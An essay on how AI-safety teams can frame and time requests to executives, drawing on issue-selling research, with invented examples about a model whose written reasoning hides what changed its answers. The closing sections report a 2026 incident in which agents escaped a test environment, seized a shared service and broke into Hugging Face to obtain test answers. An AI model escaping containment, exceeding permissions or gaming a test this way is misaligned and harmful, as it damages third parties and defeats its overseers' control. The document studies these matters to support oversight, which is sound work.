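These studies disagree much less once we separate what employees say from what works. Sonenshein's students wrote what they thought a company would accept, and surveys by Mayer and colleagues suggest that many employees misjudge this. The remaining disagreement seems to depend on the company and the listener. Andersson and Bateman found that the company's existing outlook affected whether some tactics worked, and Mayer and colleagues found that a moral argument needed a link to the company's values.

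Mayer warned that moral language can backfire if it isn't tied to the organisation's main purpose, because it draws attention to how little the issue has to do with that purpose. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which managers at a water utility would support more readily than managers at a paper mill.

An AI developer that has publicly promised to build safe systems is closer to the water utility. But capability teams can also claim to serve that mission, so citing a specific commitment is more useful than appealing to safety in general. If the company has said that it will not release a model it cannot monitor, a safety team can quote that commitment alongside a test result that shows monitoring getting worse. An executive can't easily dismiss a moral argument as irrelevant when it is made in the company's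 own words.

Mayer and colleagues also examined why the combination worked. They found evidence that it made managers feel obligated, measured as the guilt they expected to feel, but not that it inspired them. An executive may therefore agree because refusing would feel like breaking a promise. Relying on that feeling at every budget review could strain the team's relationship with the executive, although the study did not test repeated requests.

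Which argument works also depends on the listener. Mayer also presented three studies of how a company's reasons for valuing diversity affected managers' hiring decisions. The business case worked better with white men, and the moral case with women and members of minorities. Innovations Report's *To change a company practice, argue in language of target group* draws a similar lesson from the environmental group that Howard-Grenville studied. That research included 26 interviews about earlier attempts, including failures, whereas much previous work had concentrated on successful sellers.

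Rank affects what people feel able to say when they raise a concern. According to Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society*, Sonenshein found that the more power people have, the more closely their public arguments match their beliefs. It may therefore make sense for a senior sponsor to make the moral argument to the chief executive while the safety team supplies the measurements.

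A business case can still be useful. *The Business Case for Sustainability* (2024) surveys its role in corporate environmental work and concludes that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for sustainable innovation. It sometimes helps, but companies can also fixate on finding one to the point that the search gets in the way. A safety team that waits until it can prove a financial return may wait a long time, since the benefit of much safety work is in preventing something from happening.

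### Ashford and Detert's advice

Susan Ashford, who worked on many of these studies, and James Detert turned the research into advice for managers. Their January 2015 Harvard Business Review article, *Get the Boss to Buy In*, opens with an engineering manager they call John Healy. Healy wanted his company to adopt a safer and cheaper technology for cleaning gas, but his boss had chosen the existing system only a year before. In his presentation, Healy compared the two systems using data from similar plants. He also mentioned that user reviews of the new technology had appeared only in the past few months, so his boss could change course without admitting a mistake. A safety researcher often faces the same difficulty, because the executive who must fund a new safeguard may have approved the old one.

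University of Michigan News' *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* lists the seven tactics the article recommends. The table splits the framing tactic in two because the evidence for each half is different.

| Advice | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Learn the audience's goals, values and knowledge, and adapt the pitch to them | Studies in which different managers responded to different arguments |
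| Show how the idea fits the organisation's larger aims | Managers' accounts in the 2001 study, and surveys on moral language |
| Present the idea as an opportunity and not as a response to a threat | Mixed |
| Keep passion from turning into anger | Plausible, but the studies described above did not test it |
| Wait for the right moment | Managers' accounts in the 2001 study |
| Involve allies | Managers' accounts in the 2001 study |
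| Use the kinds of data and the formats that leaders prefer | Managers' accounts in the 2001 study, and their views on image risk in 1997 |
| Bring specific fixes for any problem | Case studies of attempts that failed without one |

Ashford told University of Michigan News that managers who use these tactics have more success than those who don't, but the more successful managers may also have had better ideas or more sympathetic bosses. The advice deserves some weight because several studies reach similar conclusions, though it doesn't include an estimate of how much each tactic helps.

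The recommendation to avoid framing a concern as a threat is the hardest to support. Managers notice threats more readily than opportunities, and in König and colleagues' study the prospect of loss sometimes did free resources. Vacquier and colleagues classified each issue in their interviews as a risk or an opportunity. In the food and car companies, the decision-maker recognized all seven risks and six of the seven opportunities. One failure in fourteen cases is too few to show which label works better, but managers can win recognition for a risk. Safety teams also have to consider honesty. A concern about a model that conceals what it is doing is a warning, and an executive who later realizes that the team presented it as an opportunity may trust the next report less.

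### Bringing a problem or a solution

Labeling an issue is only part of how executives judge it. In the model Dutton and Duncan (1987) propose in *The creation of momentum for change*, something prompts decision-makers to look at an issue, and they then assess how urgent it is and how feasible it would be to address. Together, the two assessments determine how much momentum for change builds. *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks* (2007) contrasts this deliberate assessment with the more automatic, emotional reaction to a threat or an opportunity. A safety team that presents only a problem may convince an executive that it is urgent without showing whether anyone can solve it.

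Alt and Craig (2016), in *Selling Issues with Solutions*, point out that earlier research confused presenting an issue with devising an answer to it. They note that many attempts to sell social issues fail because the seller has no viable solution. *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* (2025) likewise argues that reform efforts do better when people have practical options.

A rule that nobody may raise a problem without a solution would still be dangerous at an AI developer. The person who discovers that a model behaves badly often cannot fix it, and perhaps nobody yet knows how. Proposing a solution can also narrow the discussion too early. If a team reports a fault and asks for chips at the same time, an executive who refuses the chips may feel that they have dealt with the fault. Vacquier and colleagues list many issues as proposals, but they list the braking fault at the car-parts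 maker as a malfunction that a manager denounced, and the manager's effort still succeeded.

A team seeking support for research can propose a defined next step instead of a solution, stating what it would test, how long the test would take and which decision the result would inform. This makes the proposal more feasible without promising to repair the model. It also helps to state the problem and the request separately, and to ask what the company will do about the problem if it refuses the request. An executive can then refuse the compute and choose another response, such as limiting what the model may do unsupervised, but still has to acknowledge the concern.

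### An invented example in five frames

In this invented example, a safety team monitors its company's models partly by reading their reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a task before answering. The team plants hints in 2,000 test problems and looks at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The previous model's reasoning mentioned the hint in 71% of those cases, but the new model's reasoning mentions it in only 48%.

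The team does not know why. It wants 60 chips for six weeks, or about 60,000 chip-hours, to train several small models with different stages of training left out and see which stage causes the drop. The result and the number of chips are the same in all five versions of the request.

The team could present the result as a catastrophic risk:

> We read our models' reasoning partly to find out whether one of them is working against us. In about half the cases in our latest test, up from under a third, the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer. If a more capable model were planning serious harm, we might not see it. We have promised publicly to keep this check working. With 60 chips for six weeks, we can look for the stage of training that is weakening it.

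A planted hint is harmless, so the team needs evidence that the model also leaves things out when it is doing something it shouldn't. The team must also explain why other safeguards would not catch the same behaviour. This version suits a chief executive or head of research who has spoken publicly about such dangers, because the moral argument then fits their own commitments. It could lead to much more than extra compute, such as a delayed release or a board briefing. An executive who feels that the company is losing control could also order another round of the usual tests, so the request ends with a specific study.

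For the head of product, the same result could be a question of reliability:

> Customers read the model's reasoning to find out why it got a task wrong. In about half of our test cases, the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer. Engineers who rely on the reasoning will look for the fault in the wrong place. With 60 chips for six weeks, we can look for the training stage that causes these omissions.

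Here the team needs cases from actual customers. Support records might show that customers' engineers spent days following a misleading explanation, or that they complain more about the new model than the old one. The head of product can then weigh the study against other repairs and set a deadline for it. But product managers may settle for explanations that customers find clearer, even if they are no more accurate. They may also give the work to their own engineers, who would have no reason to examine the cases that worry the safety team most.

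A version for the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, would start from what the company has told the authorities:

> We told the regulator in our safety filing that one of our safeguards is reading the model's reasoning. Our latest results suggest this safeguard is weaker than the filing implies. We need 60 chips for six weeks to find out why, so that the next filing is accurate and describes what we are doing about it.

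The most important evidence is the wording of the filing and a lawyer's opinion on whether the test result affects it. A researcher should not announce a breach on their own authority. The general counsel may not control any chips, but other executives will find it hard to ignore advice that the company has a legal duty to act. Liff and Wikström similarly suggest that legal duties helped the Swedish health unit influence managers. The likely response is a corrected filing and a record of further tests. Counsel might also restrict who can see the results, or support only as much testing as the law requires.

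The team could appeal to the company's reputation instead:

> We tell users on our website that they can see how the model reached its answer. An outside researcher could repeat our test within days and report that this is often untrue. With 60 chips for six weeks, we can look for the cause before someone else publishes the finding.

To support this version, the team should collect the company's public statements and ask someone outside the team how easily others could repeat the test. This version suits the head of communications, or a chief executive who is about to present the model in public. Its weakness is that the easiest responses, such as rewording the website and preparing a statement for journalists, need no compute, so the team could convince leadership and still not get the chips it wanted.

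Finally, the team could present the study as a precondition for further scaling, meaning the training of a larger and more capable model:

> The plan for the next model relies on an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning during long tasks. If the reasoning leaves out what matters in half the cases, we will need a different monitor or shorter tasks. We would rather find that out now than halfway through training. The study needs 60 chips for six weeks, about a thousandth of the compute planned for the training run.

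The team has to show that the plan depends on the monitor and that the study can finish before training begins. This version suits both the head of research and the leader of the capability team, who might otherwise oppose the request but has a reason to avoid a late change of plan. The team asks for a place in the schedule, which sets a point at which executives must decide what to do with the result. But if nobody has made monitoring a condition of the run, the head of research can reply that training will go ahead without it. The team would then have to argue for making monitoring a condition before it could ask for chips.

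If the head of research decides on extra chip time, the scaling version is probably the best opening, because chips are the most obvious thing for that executive to grant. If catastrophic risk is the team's main reason for asking, the same document should still include it, since an executive who never hears the reason may later approve a cheaper study that doesn't address it. Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed a newspaper's response to digital publishing and found that threat and opportunity frames could coexist within the same organization. The team can therefore stress reliability to the head of product and catastrophic risk to the chief executive, but the two are likely to compare what they heard, so the figures and the stated uncertainty have to be the same in both versions.

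## The costs of recasting safety as a business or reputation issue

A safety team that argues from revenue or reputation gives executives a business reason to agree. The executives can then judge the request, and later ones like it, by business standards. The team may decide that the compute is worth this, but some of the drawbacks appear only months later, when it is hard to argue the case differently.

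Most of the evidence comes from responsible-AI staff, who work to make a company's AI products fair, transparent and accountable. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) drew on interviews with 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California, 15 of whom had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. More than half worked on the issue alone, and 11 did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with 25 people, four of them machine-learning workers with no ethics role, and about 40 hours of observation at industry talks, conferences and webinars.

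These accounts are now dated, and the interviewees worried mainly about biased or opaque products, not about agents that escape from a test environment. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025 and finds that, since 2023, researchers have described more specialised jobs, routine fairness testing and mandatory internal checks. Yet nearly all the studies mention that this work gets less organisational support than building and releasing AI. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments, so the literature is stronger evidence of the pressure on staff than of its causes.

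### Concerns without a business case

A PhD student whom Ali and colleagues call James interned for three months at a large company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team studied whether the company should add friction to its AI products to make them less harmful. To persuade anyone, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by adding friction. James never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Finding such evidence would have required data work that the company's systems did not support well.

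The standard was one-sided, since nobody had to prove that leaving the products alone was profitable in the long run. A team that argues for safety on business grounds takes on the burden of proving that its work is profitable, which is seldom possible for preventive work.

Some concerns fail to win support even when good figures back them, because the fix makes the product less attractive. Another interviewee, called Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when the fault annoys customers, but works badly when they like it, as they may with a model that flatters them or an agent that finishes tasks faster by ignoring its permissions.

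Safety work judged by business standards also tends to be measured with business metrics. The practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed often had to report their work in terms of clicks, new users or customer churn, even when these had little to do with it. They saw misleading metrics as a bigger threat than having no metrics. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described giving engineers a fairness tool. The engineers wanted to know whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. Safety teams that promise executives measurable results will tend to choose work they can measure.

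We can't tell from these interviews how many of the neglected concerns would have done better with a moral argument. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch, and such executives might have rejected a moral argument too. Framing safety as a business or reputation issue probably does more damage earlier, when teams decide which concerns to raise. Sonenshein's students already leaned towards economic reasons when they wrote to a boss, and a team that has learned to do the same may never mention a concern it can't justify economically.

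### Harms larger than the company

Better data might have helped James, but it would not help with the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In an invented example, a model has a 0.5% chance of causing an event that would cost society $20 trillion. The developer is worth $500 billion, and a $5 billion safeguard would eliminate the risk.

| | For the company | For society |
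|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event happens | $500 billion | $20 trillion |
| Expected loss, at a 0.5% chance | $2.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected saving for each dollar spent | $0.50 | $20 |

The safeguard would save society twenty times its cost, but the company would spend twice what it could expect to save. Even with perfect information, executives who honestly followed the business case would turn it down. They would still turn it down if the event cost $40 trillion, because society's expected loss would double but the company's would stay at $2.5 billion.

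A higher share price would change their minds. Once the company is worth more than $1 trillion, its expected loss exceeds the safeguard's $5 billion cost, so a developer worth $2 trillion should buy the safeguard. If the cost recurred every year and the developer's value fell to $900 billion, it should stop paying, even though its model would be as dangerous as before.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care, because it can lose no more than its assets. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay.

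The invented figures leave out some reasons why a company might buy the safeguard anyway. Its executives would have to live in the damaged society too, and many of its shareholders own stakes in other companies that the event would also ruin. These losses don't appear in the company's accounts, so a team that presents only a business case never mentions them. The probability is also disputable, because nobody can measure a 0.5% chance of something unprecedented. An executive who prefers 0.05% can cut the company's expected loss to $250 million without being obviously wrong, even though the safeguard would still save society twice its cost at that lower probability.

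*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies largely take a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risks. Many are start-ups with enormous losses, so their managers probably feel pressure to survive as well as to win the market. The paper proposes a law requiring AI companies to insure against these risks, which would lead insurers to enforce minimum precautions. Some of the loss that a company now ignores would then appear in its budget as a premium, which its safety team could point to. Without such a law, a $5 billion cost would still exceed a $2.5 billion expected loss, however the safety team described it.

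### Support that depends on the numbers

A team that wins support for commercial reasons can lose it when those reasons disappear. In the earlier invented example, a model's written reasoning leaves out hints that changed its answers. Suppose the head of product agrees to the study because customers complain about misleading explanations. Two weeks later the designers hide most of the reasoning behind a button, and the complaints stop. The head of product no longer has a reason to pay for the study, even though the reasoning still leaves out the hints.

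Diversity programmes offer some evidence that support weakens in this way. According to Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working*, when a company's performance declines, people who believe in the business case for diversity are more likely to think its diversity efforts are ineffective and to favour dropping them. The finding concerns people's opinions, and these people may have cared less about diversity from the start. Still, we would expect the same of anyone who supports a programme for its returns.

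Several people in Metcalf and colleagues' study said that companies take up ethics once they can afford to, and tend to discuss it only when confident of their long-term survival. Some excused smaller companies as not yet profitable enough. One executive worried that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules its competitors ignored. If executives see safety work as something they can afford only in good times, a safety team should expect cuts when a rival pulls ahead.

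In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that this has happened at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong compares governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes, and concludes that under competitive pressure, ethical oversight can formally remain in place while losing its influence over decisions. The method is better suited to showing that formal structures remain than that they have lost influence, because documents seldom record why an executive overruled someone.

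Reorganisations can end support for a safety team even when the company is doing well. James's team had three bosses in three months. A business argument is usually tied to one executive's targets, so it may not persuade a successor with different ones. A written company commitment is more likely to survive a change of manager.

### Visible incidents and rare harms

Rakova and colleagues found that organisations most often acted in response to "catastrophic media attention" and the press's falling tolerance for the status quo. Some practitioners used this to their advantage by asking hypothetical questions in decision-making meetings, such as what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several said their leaders saw reputational risk as the biggest incentive for responsible-AI work.

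The question works because executives can imagine the article, but it leads them to favour harms that a journalist could show to readers, such as a biased photo filter or a chatbot that insults a customer, over harms that are rare, technical or still to come. Calculating the company's expected losses can also mislead them. Suppose the company in the invented example also has a 10% chance of an embarrassing product failure that would cost it $30 billion. Its expected loss from the failure is $3 billion, slightly more than the $2.5 billion it expects to lose from the catastrophe, so it would give the product failure priority. If the failure would also cost society $30 billion, society's expected loss from the catastrophe is 33 times its expected loss from the product failure.

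Outside pressure also seems to shape which concerns practitioners put first. Four of the 161 studies in the review compared how practitioners ranked different responsible-AI concerns. Privacy consistently came first, which the reviewers connect with existing privacy regulation. The ranking of the other concerns varied between studies.

Metcalf and colleagues say whole industries can develop the same blind spots. Companies study one another's public scandals but rarely discuss the products they decided not to launch, so they all learn to avoid the last disaster. The researchers also draw on Diane Vaughan's history of the Challenger space shuttle, in which NASA's engineers and managers came to share a view of the risks that let them carry on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong. Treating safety as a reputation issue encourages the same habit of carrying on despite warnings. If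 a model does something dangerous in testing and nobody outside the company hears of it, the company's reputation isn't damaged, so a year of such near misses can look like a good record.

Publicity does sometimes help with severe risks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave executives a vivid example of agents getting out of control. A team that wants chips for better containment can now argue that the work protects the company's reputation, which would have sounded far-fetched two years earlier. A team that studies whether models conceal their aims may be working on an equally serious problem, but it has no such incident to cite.

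### Looking safe and being open

The damage to a company's reputation depends on how likely the harm is, how likely outsiders are to find out, and how badly they would react. A company can reduce the damage by preventing the harm, but it can also keep the problem quiet or prepare a good response. The last two are usually cheaper, so a safety team that sells its work as protection for the company's reputation is competing with the communications department.

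An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". The researchers list white papers, blog posts and new ethics initiatives among the ways companies make a show of concern. They don't accuse the staff of bad faith, and some of this work is useful. But a company rewarded for being seen to try has less reason to check whether its efforts worked. The review of later studies points to a similar problem in finance, human resources and healthcare, where organisations often formally required fairness testing without providing systematic support or people with the expertise to do it.

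Disclosure is the more serious problem for a safety team, because the team produces information that could embarrass the company. If it finds that a safeguard works half as well as the company has claimed, the result is a reputational risk. Executives who have funded the team to protect the company's name then have a reason to restrict who sees the result, or to choose tests likely to go well. Metcalf and colleagues say that companies don't address biases their own researchers have found until someone challenges them in public. They support this with facial recognition, where an outside audit exposed errors in commercial products, but one well-known case can't establish how often this happens.

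Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn about the problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four who agreed would not let the researchers record them.

A company usually looks better if it discloses a problem before others do, so concern for reputation can favour openness when outsiders are likely to find the problem anyway, as in the reputation version of the invented request. The incentive to stay quiet is strongest for results that only the developer can produce, such as tests on an unreleased model, and these include much of the most important safety evidence.

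### Doubts about motive

A business frame can also change how people who hear it see the company. The best experimental evidence again comes from research on diversity. *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) distinguishes a business case, which values diversity because it improves performance, from a fairness case, which presents it as the right thing to do. Carrier Management (2022) reports that the researchers used automated language analysis on the online diversity statements of every Fortune 500 company. About 80% made a business case and fewer than 5% made a fairness case.

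The researchers then ran five online experiments with LGBTQ professionals, women looking for technical jobs and Black students. Participants read a fictional company's diversity statement and answered questions about how much they would feel they belonged there. About 2,500 people took part, according to a summary by Wellable, a workplace-wellness company. Those from underrepresented groups who read the business case expected to feel 11% less belonging than those who read the fairness case, and worried 16% more about being stereotyped.

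Rattan explained the effect to TIME as social identity threat, the feeling that others may judge you through stereotypes about your group. A company that says it wants women because they improve results invites women to wonder what it thinks women are like. In one experiment, men performed the same in a job interview whichever case they had read, which fits this explanation.

The explanation also limits how far the finding applies to AI safety. Safety researchers do not generally face stereotypes of this kind, and the participants were judging public statements by imaginary employers, not a memo from a colleague. The experiments also do not show that a moral argument is the best choice. In London Business School's *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, Georgeac and Rattan recommend giving no justification at all. Their advice is about commitments that a company announces,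 whereas a team asking for 60 chips has to explain why it wants them.

More generally, people who hear that a company values something for its returns may conclude that it would stop valuing it if the returns stopped. A prospective safety researcher who reads that a developer invests in alignment because customers pay for trust has reason to ask what would happen to that investment if they stopped paying. This doubt also matters commercially if the OpenAI investor who spoke to Curi was right that companies must prioritise safety to keep top researchers.

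Outsiders can also be suspicious of actions that require a sacrifice from the developer. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and cited safety, online commenters quoted in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) suggested that the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. These were only a few comments, and people might have made them about any company, but the suspicion is easier to believe when a developer has often described safety as a selling point.

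Sellers can also come under suspicion. Vacquier and colleagues, citing Sonenshein, write that sellers hide their personal reasons for raising an issue so that they won't be accused of pursuing their own interests. If a safety researcher argues for months about customer complaints and colleagues then discover that the researcher was really worried about catastrophe, they may feel misled, even though every figure was accurate.

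### What a business frame can achieve

Anyone who objects to business arguments has to say what a safety team should do when an executive won't listen to any other kind. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026) takes the firmest position, arguing that responsible AI cannot spread if researchers only criticise harmful systems. It says they should pursue ethical aims and business value together, because companies will otherwise use little of their work. On this view, a safety team needs compute to protect anyone, and a modest safeguard that a company adopts does more good than a better one it rejects.

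Moral arguments can also fail to reach the people who have to act on them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve a technology organisation's responsible AI templates, checklists and audits. Drawing on meeting observations and conversations with staff, it found that the more pressing obstacle was practitioners' resistance to engaging with the tools at all. The study covers one organisation and included only five formal interviews. Still, its title describes a familiar difficulty, since an engineer who thinks the issue is irrelevant to their model will not respond to an appeal to take it seriously.

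*Pitching for Social Change* (2018), by Christopher Wickert and Frank de Bakker, examines managers of corporate social responsibility (CSR), who do this kind of selling for a living. Their department deals with a company's effects on society and the environment. According to IÉSEG's *How to “sell” CSR in large companies*, the two researchers interviewed 54 CSR managers at German multinationals and later conducted 45 more interviews. One manager described the department as "an internal NGO". Most of the managers had little formal power, so they looked for allies, worked towards a series of small wins, changed how they dressed and adapted their language to each listener.

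Wickert and de Bakker (2019), in *How CSR Managers Can Inspire Other Leaders to Act on Sustainability*, describe the arguments CSR managers used with different colleagues. People with a background in finance wanted numbers and a business case. Those in marketing, investor relations and human resources responded better to arguments about reputation and long-term effects on customers or recruits. Shop-floor workers cared more about doing the right thing, regardless of its effect on profits. Managers had more success getting factory workers to handle hazardous materials more carefully when they talked about responsibility for oneself and one's colleagues than when they cited company objectives.

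Many of the CSR managers' chief executives had already accepted CSR as a "must have", and the resistance came from middle managers who said that the new tasks conflicted with their financial goals. A safety team at an AI developer may meet the same objection from a head of product. However, the CSR managers were reporting what they believed had worked, mostly in interviews from 2012 and 2013. They were also asking colleagues to change how they bought supplies or recycled waste, and hardly any of these changes would have required another department to give up as much as a capability team does when it gives up a large block of chips.

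People may also become committed to safety work by doing it. An engineer who runs a safety test every week because a customer requires it may come to see the test as part of good engineering and object if someone removes it. The review of 161 studies offers some support for this. One study found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools, and others found companies that included good documentation in staff performance targets. Rakova and colleagues reported several cases in which a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. None of these studies followed people closely enough to show that their values had changed as well as their routines.

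Researchers on corporate responsibility disagree about the long-term effect of focusing on business outcomes. *Vocabularies of Motive for Corporate Social Responsibility*, a history of the German debate from 1970 to 2014, suggests that this focus might strengthen responsibility by drawing attention to solutions that benefit both the company and society, or it might crowd out other motives and confine responsibility to a few profitable niches. Both could happen at the same AI developer, with product reliability improving quickly while research on dangers that are unprofitable to address makes no progress.

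A seller does not have to choose a single argument. *Working the net*, a comparison of several cases, found that activists inside companies argued both that the world needs to change and that the company must manage its risks. *Selling Issues with Solutions* proposes that sellers draw on the different values already present in the organisation and in the person they are trying to persuade. This agrees with the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, in which moral language worked best when employees tied it to the organisation's mission.

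### Which costs survive these replies

The gap between the company's losses and society's remains almost unchanged. Patience and good relationships can't close it, and combining business and moral arguments helps only because the moral argument covers what the business argument leaves out. The gap does close when one safeguard serves two purposes. If a monitor that stops agents from deleting customers' files would also catch an agent sabotaging its own evaluation, the company can justify funding protection against the rare failure by the need to prevent the ordinary ones. A safety team should look hard for such overlaps and be candid about the work they don't cover. Research on whether a model is deliberately hiding something may have no everyday use for years, and someone will have to fund it for its own sake.

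The incentive to hide bad results also remains, mainly when a team argues from reputation. A team can make a business case from reliability or the cost of late repairs without promising to protect the company's image. Some practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study did this when they argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. If only the reputation argument will work, the team should settle who will see the results before running the tests, because executives will find it harder to agree to openness once they know the results are bad.

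The managers Wickert and de Bakker studied used pilot projects to start a practice and then extended it. A safety team could likewise pilot a test while its business argument still holds, then get it made a condition of release. This might make the team less dependent on favourable numbers, because somebody would have to propose removing the test, which is harder than letting an optional project lapse. A severe enough commercial crisis could still overturn the rule.

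Combining arguments should also keep some concerns that have no business case from being dropped. Kate's habit of leaving out the word "ethics" may have been wise for one product team, but if every team does the same, executives will hear only about problems that affect the product. A team could guard against this by listing the concerns it chose not to raise because they lacked a business case, and reviewing the list with its sponsor every few months. It could also reserve some of its own compute for these concerns, so that it doesn't have to compete for approval for each one.

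The pressure to focus on visible incidents is harder to judge. A public failure brings attention and money that a careful argument may not, and a safety team would be foolish to refuse them. While executives are still worried about the failure in the news, the team can ask for a safeguard against all failures of that kind, but the executives may decide that fixing the one fault is enough.

Of these drawbacks, doubt about a safety team's motives has the weakest evidence, because the experiments concern a different issue and depend partly on stereotypes. It is also the easiest to limit. A researcher loses very little by telling the head of product, "This will reduce complaints, and I also think it matters for a more serious reason," and has nothing to explain later.

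## Choosing when to raise a concern

A safety team also has to choose when to present a concern. The managers in the 2001 study kept working on their issues while they waited for a good moment. At an AI developer, a good moment could come while a plan is still a draft, during a budget round, before a release, or just after something has gone wrong.

### Early or late, once or repeatedly

A plan is easiest to change early, when the safety team usually has little evidence. Six months before a training run, the head of research can change how the company will monitor it by rewriting a page of the plan, whereas the same change two weeks before the run may leave thousands of reserved chips idle. But at six months the team has tested only a weaker model, and executives can reasonably reply that the next one may behave differently.

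A safety team can get round this by raising the issue twice. It first asks executives what result would change the plan, before anyone knows how the model will score, and later brings them the result. OpenAI did something similar with its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on what it will do as models reach dangerous levels of ability. It published the first version in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as well before its models approached those levels.

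Studies take time, so the team has to plan backward from the date of the decision. If the head of research will settle the plan for the next model on 1 April, the study in the invented request for 60 chips for six weeks must start by 18 February, or a week earlier if the team wants time to check the results. If the company sets first-quarter budgets in December, the team has to ask in December for evidence it will use in April. If it misses that round, it will depend on a mid-quarter request, and OpenAI's executives reportedly refused such requests routinely.

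Budget rounds are a good time to ask for research compute, because executives are already comparing requests for chips. Release decisions are a good time to present evidence that executives have agreed in advance to consider, because they must approve or delay the model by a certain date. A team that first mentions a problem in the week before launch may be right, but colleagues who have worked towards the date for months will want to know why they weren't told earlier. If the team has only just found the problem, it should still raise it.

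A safety team will usually have to raise an issue more than once. Sending the same memo every quarter probably makes the request easier to refuse. The team has a better reason to raise the issue again when it has a new result, when a new decision depends on the issue, or when someone new controls the chips.

### Preparing a proposal before attention arrives

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues reach the US government's agenda. He argued that three things develop more or less separately: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of administration. A policy window is a short period when advocates can bring the three together. Some windows are predictable, such as a budget cycle or the expiry of a law, and others open after a disaster.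 Advocates who wait until a window opens to design a proposal are usually too late, so successful advocates tend to spend years beforehand developing an idea and getting others used to it.

For a safety team, the problem might be a failed test or a security breach, and the political conditions are what executives, investors and regulators want at the time. The team controls only the proposal. It can keep a costed plan that lists the chips and engineers it needs, the work that would have to wait, and what could start within a week. The team needs to revise this plan regularly, because last year's estimate may be based on chips or models the company no longer uses.

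Policy windows are easier to identify afterwards than at the time. It is tempting to judge whether a window was open by whether the proposal succeeded. Companies also differ from governments in that a chief executive can reallocate chips on any day and take them back just as quickly. Kingdon's theory is therefore better support for preparing early than for predicting when executives will listen.

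### Why a narrow escape may reassure managers

A company may have several warnings before its executives take one seriously. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined why in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants judged the manager by the outcome, even when luck had produced it, giving similar ratings after the success and the near miss and different ones after the failure.

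In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the risk felt smaller to these people, who did not necessarily think failure was less probable.

A few runs without harm justify some reassurance, but often very little. Suppose a team thinks an agent's chance of escaping a test environment on each run is equally likely to be 10% or 2%. Three runs without an escape would occur 73% of the time at the higher rate and 94% of the time at the lower one. After three such runs, the team should reduce its confidence in the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. If an agent got halfway out during one of them, the team should probably become more worried.

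OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a sequence similar to these experiments. By late May 2026, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages through a shared service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, restricted how agents could use it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The escape that led to the Hugging Face incident began the next day, through a different flaw.

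The resemblance is only partial. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, so they may have lacked information rather than been reassured by a lucky outcome. They also acted firmly on 5 July, but against the faults that agents had already used. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

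How a team describes a near miss may affect what executives do about it. In later experiments on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people were more willing to take precautions when an account stressed how close the harm had come than when it stressed that no harm had occurred. A safety team reporting on 5 July would have done better to begin with what the agents could have reached next than with the lack of harm to customers.

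### The July breach and the August slowdown

The July incident happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and turned off some safeguards it uses in its products. The models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. In its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

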